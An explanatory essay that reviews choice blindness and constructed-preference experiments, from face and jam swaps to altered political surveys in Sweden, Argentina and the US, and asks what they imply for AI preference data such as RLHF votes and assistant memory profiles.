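# Choice blindness and constructed preferences: does an AI's question create the answer it learns from?

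## Stated preferences, and the assumption that they exist before the question

Companies that build AI systems learn much of what people want by asking them. Google occasionally asks users of Google AI Studio, a web tool for trying out its AI models, to compare two replies to the same prompt side by side and pick the better one. According to Google's *Feedback* policy, the company keeps the conversation, both replies, the vote, any comment the user adds, and technical details such as which model produced the reply. It uses these records to improve its products and develop its machine learning technology.

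Two bodies of research in psychology bear on what such a vote records. Experiments on choice blindness have found that people often do not object when someone shows them, as their own, a choice or answer they did not give, and many go on to explain why they made it. According to a wider literature, people often form a preference while they are answering, from whatever considerations come to mind, instead of recalling it from memory. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. If they are right, a question like Google's may help to produce the answer that the company stores. Researchers dispute how often that happens and with which kinds of question. How much it matters depends on what the AI system does with the answer.

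Elicitation is the general term for getting a person to state a preference, whether through a survey item, a comparison of two options or an hour-long interview.

### Three uses of a stated preference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs, usually choices between two replies. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Position*. People called annotators compare pairs of replies. Developers use these comparisons to train a separate reward model, which learns to predict the annotators' preferences and scores any reply. They then adjust the original language model so that its replies earn higher scores. The reward model replaces the annotators in this last step, so whatever it has learned from their answers, good or bad, passes into the system that people use.

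The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, sets out as the standard framework for reward models. Every reply has a hidden quality score, r, and the probability that an annotator picks reply A over reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When the scores are equal, the probability that the annotator picks A is 50%. When A's score is higher by 2, it is about 88%. Under this model, an annotator who picks B in that case has given a noisy reading of a difference that existed before the question.

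Google does not specify in its policy whether votes from AI Studio train a reward model. OpenAI is more explicit about training in general. According to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but if they then click thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation.

An instruction is a stated preference too, and the system acts on it at once. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should grasp what people actually want and not simply follow their words. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial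 AI* that this is because models now take more consequential actions and meet situations that their instructions do not cover. OpenAI also limits this guessing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise the point, but it should not treat its own forecast of what the user will conclude "as a decision the user has already made".

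The last use is the stored profile. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, details the user has asked it to save, standing instructions, and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that combines material from many conversations into a picture of the user. If a user describes a preference once, such as being vegetarian, ChatGPT should act on it from then on. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user once casually mentioned liking Thai food, and ChatGPT may take that into account when they later ask about lunch. An assistant can also build a profile by interviewing the user before it starts work.

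OpenAI scores its memory system on "preference adherence". Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports scores of 55.3% in 2025 and 71.3% in 2026. For a vegetarian user, the test is whether ChatGPT offers vegetarian dishes when that user asks for meal ideas. It therefore measures how well the system uses a preference that the testers take as given. A higher score doesn't show whether a real user held the preference firmly when they mentioned it, or whether they hold it now.

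### The shared assumption

All of these uses rest on the same assumption, that the preference exists before the question and the answer reports it. Ghafouri and colleagues spell it out for RLHF, where developers assume that each annotator has a preference about the reply on the screen and that the task captures it. The developers then treat the answers as ground truth, meaning data assumed to be correct. The same assumption underlies a profile that turns one remark about Thai food into a standing fact about the user, and an assistant that carries out an instruction to the letter. OpenAI's revised Model Spec allows that a person may not yet have worked out what they want, but it also directs the model to use memories and past conversations as evidence of their preferences, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports.

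The assumption is often reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues give three conditions under which it roughly holds: people agree on what they are judging, they have views that persist over time and across settings, and the question does not distort those views. Most vegetarians would meet all three. They know what the word means, they were vegetarian last month, and they will give the same answer whether the assistant asks about meat or vegetables. Many comparisons in RLHF probably meet them too, especially those where one reply is plainly better than the other.

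Some comparisons ask for a preference that people may not have. In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a ChatGPT user complained about being asked "Which response do you prefer?" when the two replies were practically the same, except that one began with a capital letter. On other occasions both replies were wrong, and the user still had to choose. Instructions for annotators can also force a choice. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, Lambert (2023) asked annotators to rate pairs of chatbot replies on a scale from 1 (A much better) to 8 (B much better), with no midpoint. Annotators who thought the replies were tied had to enter 4 or 5, which the instructions defined as a slight preference for A or B, respectively. Taken at face value, the ratings show a preference for every pair, including those for which the annotator had none.

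### The stocking study

Half a century earlier, psychologists had put people in much the same position as that ChatGPT user. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which interviewers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned the pair's position. When they asked directly whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

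Nisbett and Wilson found this result by accident, while trying and failing to influence people's choices through the smell of the garments. A companion survey of 378 people, using four nightgowns that differed from one another, also showed a preference for items on the right. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers may habitually look along the whole row before choosing, which would favour the last item they see.

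Wu calls the shoppers' explanations confabulation, which means sincerely giving reasons that cannot be the real ones. The stockings were identical, so a difference in quality cannot explain the shoppers' choices. In choice blindness experiments, the word refers more specifically to the reasons people give for a choice they never made.

Where do such reasons come from? Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who explain a choice do not consult a memory of how they made it. They ask themselves, in effect, what would plausibly lead someone to choose that way, and report the answer. In another of their studies, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. The pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, from 10% to 20% on average. Yet the students, who could remember nearly all of the pairs, almost never mentioned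 them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box. (About a third did allow that the words had probably had an effect once the experimenters asked about it directly.)

Better evidence for the proposal comes from a study in which students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with and some without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported. Yet 86% of those who had read it believed that it had increased the impact, and students who had read the scene without it predicted almost exactly the same pattern. If people can reach the same explanation without having had the experience, it probably does not come from inspecting the experience.

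The famous stocking study is easy to overinterpret. Nisbett and Wilson themselves noted that some passers-by may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, which would be concealment rather than confabulation. Position may also have tipped the choice while some other factor mattered more to the person. And Nisbett and Wilson held that people are right about their reasons whenever the real cause is also the plausible one, as it very often is.

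*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a philosophical objection that goes further. It argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the decision process itself, and introspection with reasoning after the fact. A shopper may not know what caused her choice and still be aware of making it, so the study gives no reason to distrust introspection about decisions in general. This argument may well justify trusting introspection, but it does less to justify trusting the survey answer. Anyone who writes down that the fourth pair was the best quality has recorded a difference that did not exist, even if the shopper was clearly aware of choosing.

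### Four claims

The interviewers let passers-by suppose that the stockings differed, but they never misreported anyone's choice. Choice blindness experiments do exactly that. In what is called here a swapped trial, the experimenter secretly replaces the participant's answer with a different one, as in a 2005 experiment with photographs of faces, and then asks for the reasons behind it. Discussions of AI tend to merge the two kinds of evidence. Wu, for instance, calls choice blindness the "most striking demonstration" that people assemble their preferences during elicitation. There are really four claims here, and each needs its own support:

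1. People often do not object when someone misreports their answer to them.
2. Accepting a misreported answer can change what they later prefer.
3. An honest question also shapes its answer.
4. A system that treats such answers as fixed facts will go wrong.

Choice blindness bears directly only on claims 1 and 2. It does not establish claim 3, because a person can have a settled preference and still accept a false report of it, through inattention or trust in the experimenter. Conversely, a shopper who chose one of the four nightgowns partly because it lay on the right might object at once if the interviewer handed her a different one. Her answer would then support claim 3 and count against claim 1.

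Claims 1 and 2 are also distinct from each other. ChatGPT users can read and correct a summary of what the system has stored about them. Suppose the summary is wrong about what a user likes. Claim 1 is about whether the user will object, while Claim 2 is about whether a user who lets the mistake stand will gradually develop the preference it describes. To test Claim 2, an experimenter has to measure the preference again later, since a person may accept a false report on the spot and choose as before the next day.

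Evidence for claim 3 has to come from honest questions that differ only in a feature that should not matter, such as the order of the options. The stocking study is evidence of this kind.

Claim 4 is about machines and the people who build them, so no experiment on shoppers can prove it. Much depends on how the answer is used. If the interviewers had changed the order of the four pairs for each passer-by, each pair would have been on the right about equally often, and over enough people the preference for the right would have cancelled out. A developer who collects thousands of votes can do the same with two replies. An assistant that builds a profile from a single remark by a single user can't average out such effects.

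## The choice blindness experiments with faces, food and moral surveys

The best-known evidence for claim 1, that people often do not object when someone misreports their answer, comes from psychologists at Lund University in Sweden. They borrowed their method from stage magic.

### Faces

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For six of the pairs, the experimenter also asked them to explain their choice. In three of those six, the participant was holding the photograph they had just rejected.

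The swaps always came at the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs, so every participant first completed six rounds without a swap. For each swap, the experimenter hid a second card behind each photograph, showing the opposite face. After the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the card hidden behind the chosen one across the table, covering the photograph left behind with the sleeve of the moving arm. According to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, the visible photographs had black backs, which blended into the black tabletop. About two seconds later, the participant picked up the card and began to explain the choice.

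Participants objected to only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%, at the time, counting any sign that they had noticed something wrong. The researchers excluded two of the 120 participants because they saw how the trick worked. The rest had more chances to report a swap in an interview afterwards. The experimenter asked what they had thought of the experiment, whether they had found anything odd about it, and whether they had noticed anything strange about the photographs. The experimenter then explained the trick and asked whether they had noticed anything like it. Those who said yes could look through the photographs and pick out the ones they suspected. The researchers counted correct picks even from people who also picked unswapped photographs.

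With all of this included, participants reported at most 26% of the swaps, leaving about 74% unreported. Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, put the unreported share at 70%, but the original figures support the higher number. If anything, 26% is too high, because people who catch one swap become suspicious and watch for the next. When Johansson and colleagues dropped every trial after a participant's first catch, the detection rate fell further.

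These rates count only the participants who said they noticed the swap, and others may have noticed it without saying so. Researchers dispute how many of the silent participants missed it, and *Restoring sight in choice blindness* argues that many of them noticed.

Johansson and colleagues tested whether participants missed the swaps because they had too little time or because the faces were too alike. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. Those with unlimited time reported more swaps, but those with five seconds did no better than those with two. The researchers also used two sets of face pairs, which independent raters gave average similarity scores of 5.7 and 3.4 on a scale from 1 (very dissimilar) to 10 (very similar). This difference had no effect on how many swaps people reported. Even with unlimited time and the less similar faces, participants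 objected to no more than 27% of swaps on the spot.

In a smaller computer version with men's faces, the researchers used an eye tracker to check that the 18 participants looked at the photographs both before choosing and while giving their reasons. Participants reported 37% of the swaps, and looking elsewhere doesn't explain why they missed the rest. They may have taken in too little of the first face, forgotten it during the swap, or never compared it with the second. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

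Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if their task had been to look for them. The result therefore applies to people with no reason to be suspicious, which describes most people when they answer questions. Participants also overestimated how alert they were. Before revealing the trick, the experimenter described a hypothetical experiment with swapped faces to the participants who had not voiced any suspicion. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed.

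### The reasons people gave

In Nisbett and Wilson's study with word pairs, the pairs clearly influenced the students as a group, but nobody could tell which students had named Tide because of them. A swapped trial, by contrast, can show that a particular person's reason is false. Suppose a man picks a photograph of a blonde woman, is handed one of a dark-haired woman, and says he chose her for her dark hair. That cannot be the reason for his choice, because the woman he picked was blonde.

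Johansson and colleagues treated a reason as certainly confabulated only when three independent raters all agreed that it referred to a feature unique to the face the participant ended up with. Scientific American quotes a participant who said he liked the earrings of the woman in the photograph he was holding, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

Other explanations could only have been about the original face. One participant said "because she smiled" while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. The participant had accepted the wrong photograph but still remembered something true about the one they had chosen. Still other remarks would fit anyone, such as that she had a nice face. These are probably confabulated too, since the speaker is defending a face they rejected, but their content doesn't prove it.

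The researchers had expected people's explanations of choices they had not made to be shorter, vaguer and less certain, with more nervous laughter. Raters who did not know which explanations came from swapped trials found no such differences. Participants were no more likely to be lost for words on swapped trials, and their explanations were just as emotional, detailed and confident. The only difference was that they questioned their own motives more often, though in only 5% of explanations on swapped trials.

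In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) looked more closely for differences between the reasons people gave for their real choices and for swapped ones. They repeated the face experiment with 80 people, who reported 27.5% of the swaps, and transcribed their explanations. Some participants gave their reasons without prompting, in about 20 words on average. The experimenter encouraged others to keep talking for up to a minute, and they said about 97 words. The researchers then counted hedges such as "perhaps" and "I think", pauses, laughter, nouns, adjectives, pronouns and tenses.

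The researchers found two differences, both in the longer explanations. On normal trials people used slightly more nouns (8.9% of words, against 7.8% on swapped trials) and slightly more positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%). The second difference makes sense if people still preferred the face they had originally chosen. However, neither difference appeared in the explanations from the 2005 experiment, and the researchers had made nearly fifty such comparisons, so we would expect two or three to reach the usual threshold of significance by chance.

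A safe conclusion from these experiments is that a listener cannot tell whether a reason is the real one from how sure, detailed or heartfelt it sounds. The comments that Google stores alongside its users' votes are open to the same doubt. The experiments don't show that confabulation is the norm and that truthful explanations are the ones that need arguing for, a possibility Johansson and colleagues raised as a "radical reading" of their first results. The test can identify a false reason only on swapped trials. If someone chooses a blonde woman, receives her photograph and says that he chose her for her hair, nobody can check whether he is right. People may also describe faces in such general terms that true and false explanations are bound to sound alike.

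### Jam and tea in a supermarket

Faces might be a special case, because people may take them in as a whole and struggle to put their differences into words. So for *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a tasting stall in a supermarket in Lund, where they posed as consultants checking the quality of the shop's jam and tea. Each of the 180 shoppers they recruited compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell, and the experimenters swapped either the jam or the tea.

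This time the experimenters used trick jars, each made of two small containers glued together at the base, with a lid at both ends and a paper wrapping to hide the join. One end held the first jam and the other held the second. A shopper tasted a spoonful and rated it from 1 to 10. While one experimenter asked for the rating, the other screwed the lid back on and turned the jar upside down. They repeated this with the second jar. The shopper then said which jam was better, took another spoonful from that jar, and explained the choice. Because the experimenter had turned the jar over, this spoonful was the jam the shopper had not chosen.

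Shoppers objected at once to about 14% of the swaps, almost exactly the rate for faces. Including those who said at the end that they had noticed raises the figure to about 21%. The total usually given for this study, about a third for both jam and tea, also counts shoppers who remarked that the second taste or smell was somehow different, perhaps stronger or sweeter, without realising that they had the wrong product.

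The most different pairs were cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, and teas smelling of mango and of Pernod, an aniseed spirit. Even with these, shoppers objected to no more than a fifth of the swaps on the spot and caught fewer than half in total. Unlike in the face experiment, similarity mattered, and shoppers caught significantly more swaps with the most different pair than with the most similar one.

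The shoppers could apparently tell the products apart. On a scale where 10 meant "very easy", they rated the ease of distinguishing the two samples at 7.3 for jam and 8.0 for tea. Those who had missed a swap gave much the same ratings as those whose samples had not been swapped. The two groups' confidence in their choices did not differ either, averaging 8.0 for both products, so asking about confidence would not have revealed which shoppers had just defended a jam they had not chosen.

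Perhaps the shoppers who missed the swaps didn't care enough to notice. Some can't have had much of a preference, because the experimenters asked anyone who rated both samples the same to think again and pick one. Shoppers who caught a jam swap had also rated the two jams further apart than those who missed one, as one would expect if a strong preference helps people notice. There was no such difference for tea.

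Hall and colleagues tried to make the choice matter more by promising half of the shoppers a jar or packet of whichever product they chose. They expected these shoppers to pay more attention and catch more swaps. The promise made no difference for jam, but for tea, shoppers caught 20% of swaps when they expected a gift and 46% when they did not.

The tea result has two possible explanations. People about to receive a present may have been too polite to complain, in which case the low figure understates how many noticed. Or people with nothing at stake may have claimed afterwards to have noticed more than they did, which would make the high figure too high. Hall and colleagues favour the second explanation but have no direct evidence for it. Either way, the social situation affected how many swaps people reported, so the rates in these experiments don't measure only what people noticed.

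A free packet of tea is still a small stake. Hall and colleagues accept that the effect has limits, and that anyone would notice if they came home from their wedding with a stranger.

### A moral survey that changed its own statements

Moral opinions are much closer to what companies and governments ask about in surveys than preferences for faces or jam are. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated issues that the Swedish media were then debating, including prostitution, illegal immigration and the conflict between Israel and Hamas.

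The two-page questionnaire was on a clipboard. Some of the statements that participants rated were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. Under the slip, the researchers had printed the same statements reversed. When participants folded the first page over the back of the clipboard to reach the second, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there and came off the first page. When they turned back, their ratings were still on the page, but two of them were now next to statements that meant the opposite.

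For example, one statement was that the government should be forbidden from monitoring e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to combat international crime and terrorism. The reversed version replaced "forbidden" with "permitted", so someone who had completely agreed with the ban would find their 9 next to a statement in favour of surveillance.

The experimenter asked each participant to read aloud and explain three of their answers, including the two reversed ones. To make sure that nobody had lost track of the scale, the experimenter first restated the answer in words ("so you do agree that...?"). The researchers counted a reversal as corrected if the participant objected at that point or said during the debriefing that something had felt wrong. They left out ratings of 5, since a neutral answer stays neutral when the statement is reversed.

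Participants corrected about half of the reversals, a much higher rate than for faces or jam, and made most of those corrections on the spot. Almost nobody suspected a trick. Those who objected usually blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Each person faced two reversals, and many corrected one but accepted the other. In all, 69% of participants accepted at least one.

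The reversals that people accepted had moved their position by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so the original answers were not lukewarm. Participants were more likely to correct a reversal when their original rating was extreme, but they still missed 31.4% of reversals where they had given a 1 or a 9. They may have corrected extreme ratings more often because they held those views firmly, or because the change was larger and easier to see. A reversed 9 becomes a 1, while a reversed 6 only becomes a 4. This makes it hard to say how much a strong opinion protects someone from missing a reversal.

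People who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at catching reversals. Politically active participants objected immediately more often when discussing current issues than when discussing principles. Familiarity with the particular question may therefore help more than strong convictions in general.

Participants who accepted a reversal argued for the altered position, and the more extreme it was, the more strongly they argued. Three raters read the transcripts without knowing which statements had been reversed, and judged where on the scale each speaker stood. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.71 with the altered positions on reversed statements, and 0.59 with participants' real ratings on unaltered ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. All three raters agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

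Hall and colleagues considered whether such opinions were ever real. They were reluctant to say that half of the Swedish population had no view on the most prominent current moral issues, or that an ordinary rating scale was meaningless. Hall preferred a kinder interpretation and told Scientific American that the study showed "how open and flexible people can actually be".

Another, more ordinary possibility is that someone with a settled view on surveillance trusts the completed form over their memory and then tries to defend the answer on it. The form is good evidence of what they answered a few minutes earlier.

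### How far the effect extends

Researchers have since tried the method on many other kinds of choice. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (2013) applied it to decisions about money and noted that only 20–35% of participants in earlier studies had detected the manipulation. That range is too narrow to serve as a general rule. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how sympathetic they found 20 faces on a ten-point scale, and the experimenters later showed them some ratings that were off by three points. Participants caught most of the changes, missing about 41%. When the experimenters admitted that they had altered some ratings and asked for the original ones, participants gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials, which suggests that people can accept a false answer and still remember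 their real one.

The effect also appears in young people. Sauerland and colleagues asked 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16 to choose between pairs of items such as classroom chairs, and told about half of them that their headmaster would take the answers into account. Only about 10% objected in writing when the computer displayed the chair they had rejected, whether or not they believed their school would buy it. After a questionnaire raised the possibility that choices had been altered, more than half said they had noticed. Children aged 7 to 10, who chose between toys and could speak directly to the experimenter, objected at once in more than half of the swapped trials.

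The Lund group and its collaborators later studied choice blindness in elections and policy, and then in religion. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good in the world. Across three studies, a substantial share of participants endorsed the reversed answers and gave reasons for them. Religious participants were no less likely than atheists to detect the change. When the researchers measured religious attitudes again, they had moved towards the false answers by more than one standard deviation, a large effect for psychology. This is also evidence for claim 2, because it shows that a false report can influence the answers people give next.

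## Swapped answers in political surveys

Elections offer a harder test of claim 2, that accepting a misreported answer can change what a person later prefers, because a voter may accept false answers about petrol taxes and hospitals without reconsidering her vote. Researchers in Sweden and Argentina tried much the same trick shortly before national elections. People in both countries let most of the altered answers stand, but many changed how they intended to vote only in Sweden.

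### The Swedish election compass

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Malmö and Lund during the last weeks of the 2010 general election. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens faced a conservative one, and polls showed about 10% of voters undecided between the two.

Participants first marked their voting intention on a 100 mm line, with extreme certainty for one coalition at each end and "undecided" in the middle. They then filled in an "election compass", a type of quiz, popular with the Swedish media, that matches voters to the side closest to their views. They rated their agreement, from 0% to 100%, with 12 statements on issues that divided the coalitions, such as whether to raise petrol taxes or bring back the wealth tax.

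Meanwhile the experimenter watched their answers and secretly filled in a second copy that favoured the other coalition. This copy had glue on the back and was hidden under the experimenter's notebook. When a participant handed over the questionnaire, the experimenter put the notebook down on it, and the false answers stuck on top of the real ones. The experimenters did this to 113 people, while a control group of 47 discussed their own answers.

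On average, the experimenters altered 6.8 of the 12 answers and moved each by about 36 mm on a 100 mm scale. Participants explained about four of the altered answers and corrected 22% of those. Nearly half of the participants corrected none. Those who corrected an answer said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected the experimenters.

The experimenter then laid a transparent sheet, coloured red for the left and blue for the right, over the answers and counted the total with the participant. A participant who had corrected enough answers would end up back on their own side. For 92%, the total still put them on the opposing side, and all of them accepted it as their own. Hall and colleagues call this both obvious and remarkable. It is obvious because anyone who accepts the individual answers and can count has to accept the total. The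 92% figure therefore adds little to the evidence from the individual answers, beyond showing how a few uncorrected errors can add up to a false political identity.

Finally, participants marked their voting intention again. It had moved by an average of 15.9 mm towards the false total. The control group had also explained their answers and seen a total, but their voting intention moved by 1.7 mm, so repeating the question doesn't explain the shift. The experiment can't show whether people moved because they had defended false answers or because they had seen a false total, because the same people did both.

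### What the 48% counts

The best-known result of the study is that 48% of participants were willing to consider switching sides, nearly five times the share that the polls suggested. Lund University's *Choice Blindness in Nature News* (2013) quotes a news report according to which "nearly half of all voters were open to changing their minds". The figure covers only the 113 people with altered answers, and it combines four groups:

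| Before the survey | After the false total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For one coalition | For the other coalition | 10% |
| For one coalition | Undecided | 19% |
| Undecided | For one coalition | 6% |
| Undecided | Undecided | 12% |

(The rounded shares add up to 47%.)

The people in the bottom two rows, 18% of the group, were undecided before anyone altered an answer. Comparing them with the 10% in the polls shows only that this sample of volunteers, with an average age of about 30, included more undecided voters than the polls found in the country. The 12% in the last row did not change category. That leaves 29% who abandoned their coalition during the experiment, most of them for the middle of the scale. The 10% who crossed to the other side were only about 11 people, but they moved far, by 71 mm on average.

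Strandberg's doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes* (2020), which reprints the study, instead reports that 45% shifted their voting intention towards the false total. This figure appears to leave out the 12% who stayed undecided and to add another 10% who moved at least 20 mm without leaving their side. It is a better measure of the experiment's effect on people, but it includes many who would still have voted as planned.

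Another difference is that a poll counts how many people call themselves undecided today, whereas the experiment counted how many wavered after seeing what looked like their own handwritten answers favouring the other side's policies. Becoming less sure is a sensible response to such evidence, even for someone who had good reasons for their original choice. Hall and colleagues accept that the polls were probably right about how people would vote, and argue only that the polls miss how far people could move. The experimenters revealed the trick straight after the last question, and some participants who had kept to their original side were visibly relieved. One said, "I'm not a social democrat after all!" Because the reveal came so soon, the study doesn't show whether any of the changes would have lasted until election day.

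### The same trick in Argentina

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the study before Argentina's 2015 presidential run-off between Daniel Scioli, the governing party's candidate, and Mauricio Macri of the opposition. Because Argentine parties do not fit neatly on a left-right scale, the researchers chose 12 statements that divided supporters of the outgoing president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, from her critics.

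In one experiment, three trained magicians stopped people in Buenos Aires and closely followed the Swedish procedure, including the transparent sheet. The 56 participants explained a total of 131 altered answers and caught 40% of them. As in Sweden, they attributed the discrepancy to their own mistakes. But when they saw the total, nobody who had planned to vote for either candidate changed their mind. Some said they felt too strongly to vote for the other party, while others argued that the questions didn't cover what mattered to them.

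The other experiment ran online, through a popular-science community's social media accounts, and 3,106 people finished it. After they rated all 12 statements, the website showed them four of their answers again, one at a time. For most participants, it had altered two of the four. An answer anywhere on the "agree" side became 40 out of 100, and an answer on the "disagree" side became 60. For each answer, the website asked how confident they were in it and whether they wanted to change it.

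Participants left 55% of the altered answers as they were. The paper also reports detection per person, but those figures add up to 110%, so the rate per answer is the one to use. The 45% that participants changed slightly overstates how many alterations they caught, because they also changed about 7% of the unaltered answers after reconsidering or through carelessness.

At the end, the website told the participant that a complex algorithm had found their opinions closer to those of the candidate they did not plan to vote for, then asked again how they would vote. In the group with altered answers, 5% changed their vote, against 3.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). With groups this large, a rough calculation puts the true difference below about three percentage points. Rieznik and colleagues do not say whether the control group also saw the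 algorithm's false result. If both groups did, the difference between them measures only the added effect of the two altered answers.

### Lower confidence in answers that people let stand

The online experiment also showed that people can let an altered answer stand without fully accepting it. Rieznik and colleagues found that 60% of the 816 people who left both altered answers unchanged gave both altered answers lower confidence ratings than either of their two real answers. If the alterations had made no difference, about one in six would have done so.

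Part of the confidence gap arose because the website had turned every altered answer into a lukewarm one, and people are less confident in lukewarm answers. The researchers therefore compared the altered answers with real ones at about the same point on the scale. Average confidence was 74.2 for the altered answers that people had let stand and 80.4 for the real ones. This difference was small, but it appeared for each of the 12 statements. By contrast, the supermarket shoppers who defended the wrong jam had been just as confident as everyone else.

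Rieznik and colleagues call this "unconscious detection of self-deception" and propose that a separate mechanism in the brain monitors the explanations people give themselves. Simpler explanations also fit the data. A woman who strongly favours a policy and reads that she is slightly against it may hesitate because the answer doesn't fit her opinion, even if she retains no trace of her original answer. Others may have consciously doubted the answer but not bothered to click. Whatever the cause, the result is useful because confidence ratings pick up some wrong answers that people don't correct when offered the chance.

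### Why votes moved in one country only

The Swedish participants saw more false evidence. They explained four altered answers each and let about three stand, whereas people in Buenos Aires explained 2.3 and let 1.4 stand. Online participants saw at most two altered answers, each only just past the midpoint. Within the Swedish study, people with a more lopsided false total also moved further, although the correlation was modest (0.28). But a lopsided total is also a sign that someone corrected very little, and such people may be easier to move for other reasons. Rieznik and colleagues add that votes did not shift even among people who had accepted a set of answers fully in line with the other candidate. The amount of false evidence is probably part of the explanation, but not all of it.

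The way participants learned their result could explain the outcome of the online experiment. The Swedes watched the experimenter count their answers, while the online participants in Argentina received a verdict from an algorithm, described in terms such as "machine learning". Participants who had just corrected both altered answers received the same verdict. At least ten of each participant's 12 answers were real and often contradicted the verdict, so participants had good reason to dismiss it. This does not explain why the people in Buenos Aires, who saw the same kind of count as the Swedes, did not shift either.

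Research on ordinary voting quizzes gives little reason to expect a consistent effect. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, pooled 22 studies and found that using one was associated with a change in vote choice, with an odds ratio of 1.44 (1 would mean no effect). The results varied widely, and field experiments found far smaller effects, if any, than observational studies. Undecided voters may be an exception. Epstein, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)*, tested quizzes with biased scoring on them and describe the influence as subtle but powerful, whereas most participants in Argentina had already chosen.

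The two studies also measured the vote differently. Swedish participants marked their voting intention on a line, which could record a committed voter moving 20 mm without changing sides. Argentine participants named a candidate, so a loss of enthusiasm would not have shown up. Yet about 10% of the Swedes switched sides completely. If participants in Buenos Aires had switched at the same rate, the chance of finding no switchers in a group of that size would have been well under 1%.

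The remaining possible explanation is polarization, meaning how far apart and how fixed the two camps were. The Argentine run-off was a choice between two well-known people after 12 years of rule by one political family, and many of the online participants placed themselves at the extremes of a scale from Macri to Scioli. The Swedish data also fit this explanation, on a smaller scale. Participants who kept their voting intention had been more certain of it at the start, averaging 40.5 out of 50 against 34.0 for those who changed. About half of the people the trick did not influence said they had ignored the total because of their ideological identity or how they had voted before.

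This is the most plausible explanation for what happened in Buenos Aires, but neither study tested it, and the Swedes were not lukewarm. Alternatively, the Argentine quiz may have been a poorer guide to how people would vote. The Swedish statements came from the coalitions' official platforms, whereas the Argentine candidates had published no detailed programmes. Someone who agreed with criticisms of the outgoing president could reasonably say that this didn't settle whether to vote for Macri.

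### Moving American voters to the middle

The 2016 contest between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump was at least as polarized. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, used it to test an alteration that made people's views look more moderate without reversing them. Participants compared the candidates on 12 traits, such as "trustworthy" and "experienced", by marking a point on a line that had a picture of one candidate at each end. The researchers labelled the middle 30% of the line "open-minded".

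The experimenters ran the first study on paper, at the first presidential debate and in New York parks. Of the 122 people whose data they analysed, 69 had their answers altered and 53 did not. They moved an average of 8.5 answers towards the middle, and participants corrected only 12% of those they discussed. One man had marked "experienced" at 94%, almost entirely on Clinton's side. When the experimenter showed him a mark at 59%, he explained that both candidates were experienced in their own fields.

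Almost everyone in the altered group then received a total in which most of their answers counted as open-minded, and 94% gave reasons for it. In the control group, 90% gave reasons for their real totals. One participant said it was important to be open-minded "at this point". The 94% figure should be discounted somewhat because a quarter of the group really had given mostly neutral answers, and "open-minded" is a compliment. Strandberg and colleagues acknowledge that people might have reacted differently to being called "wishy-washy".

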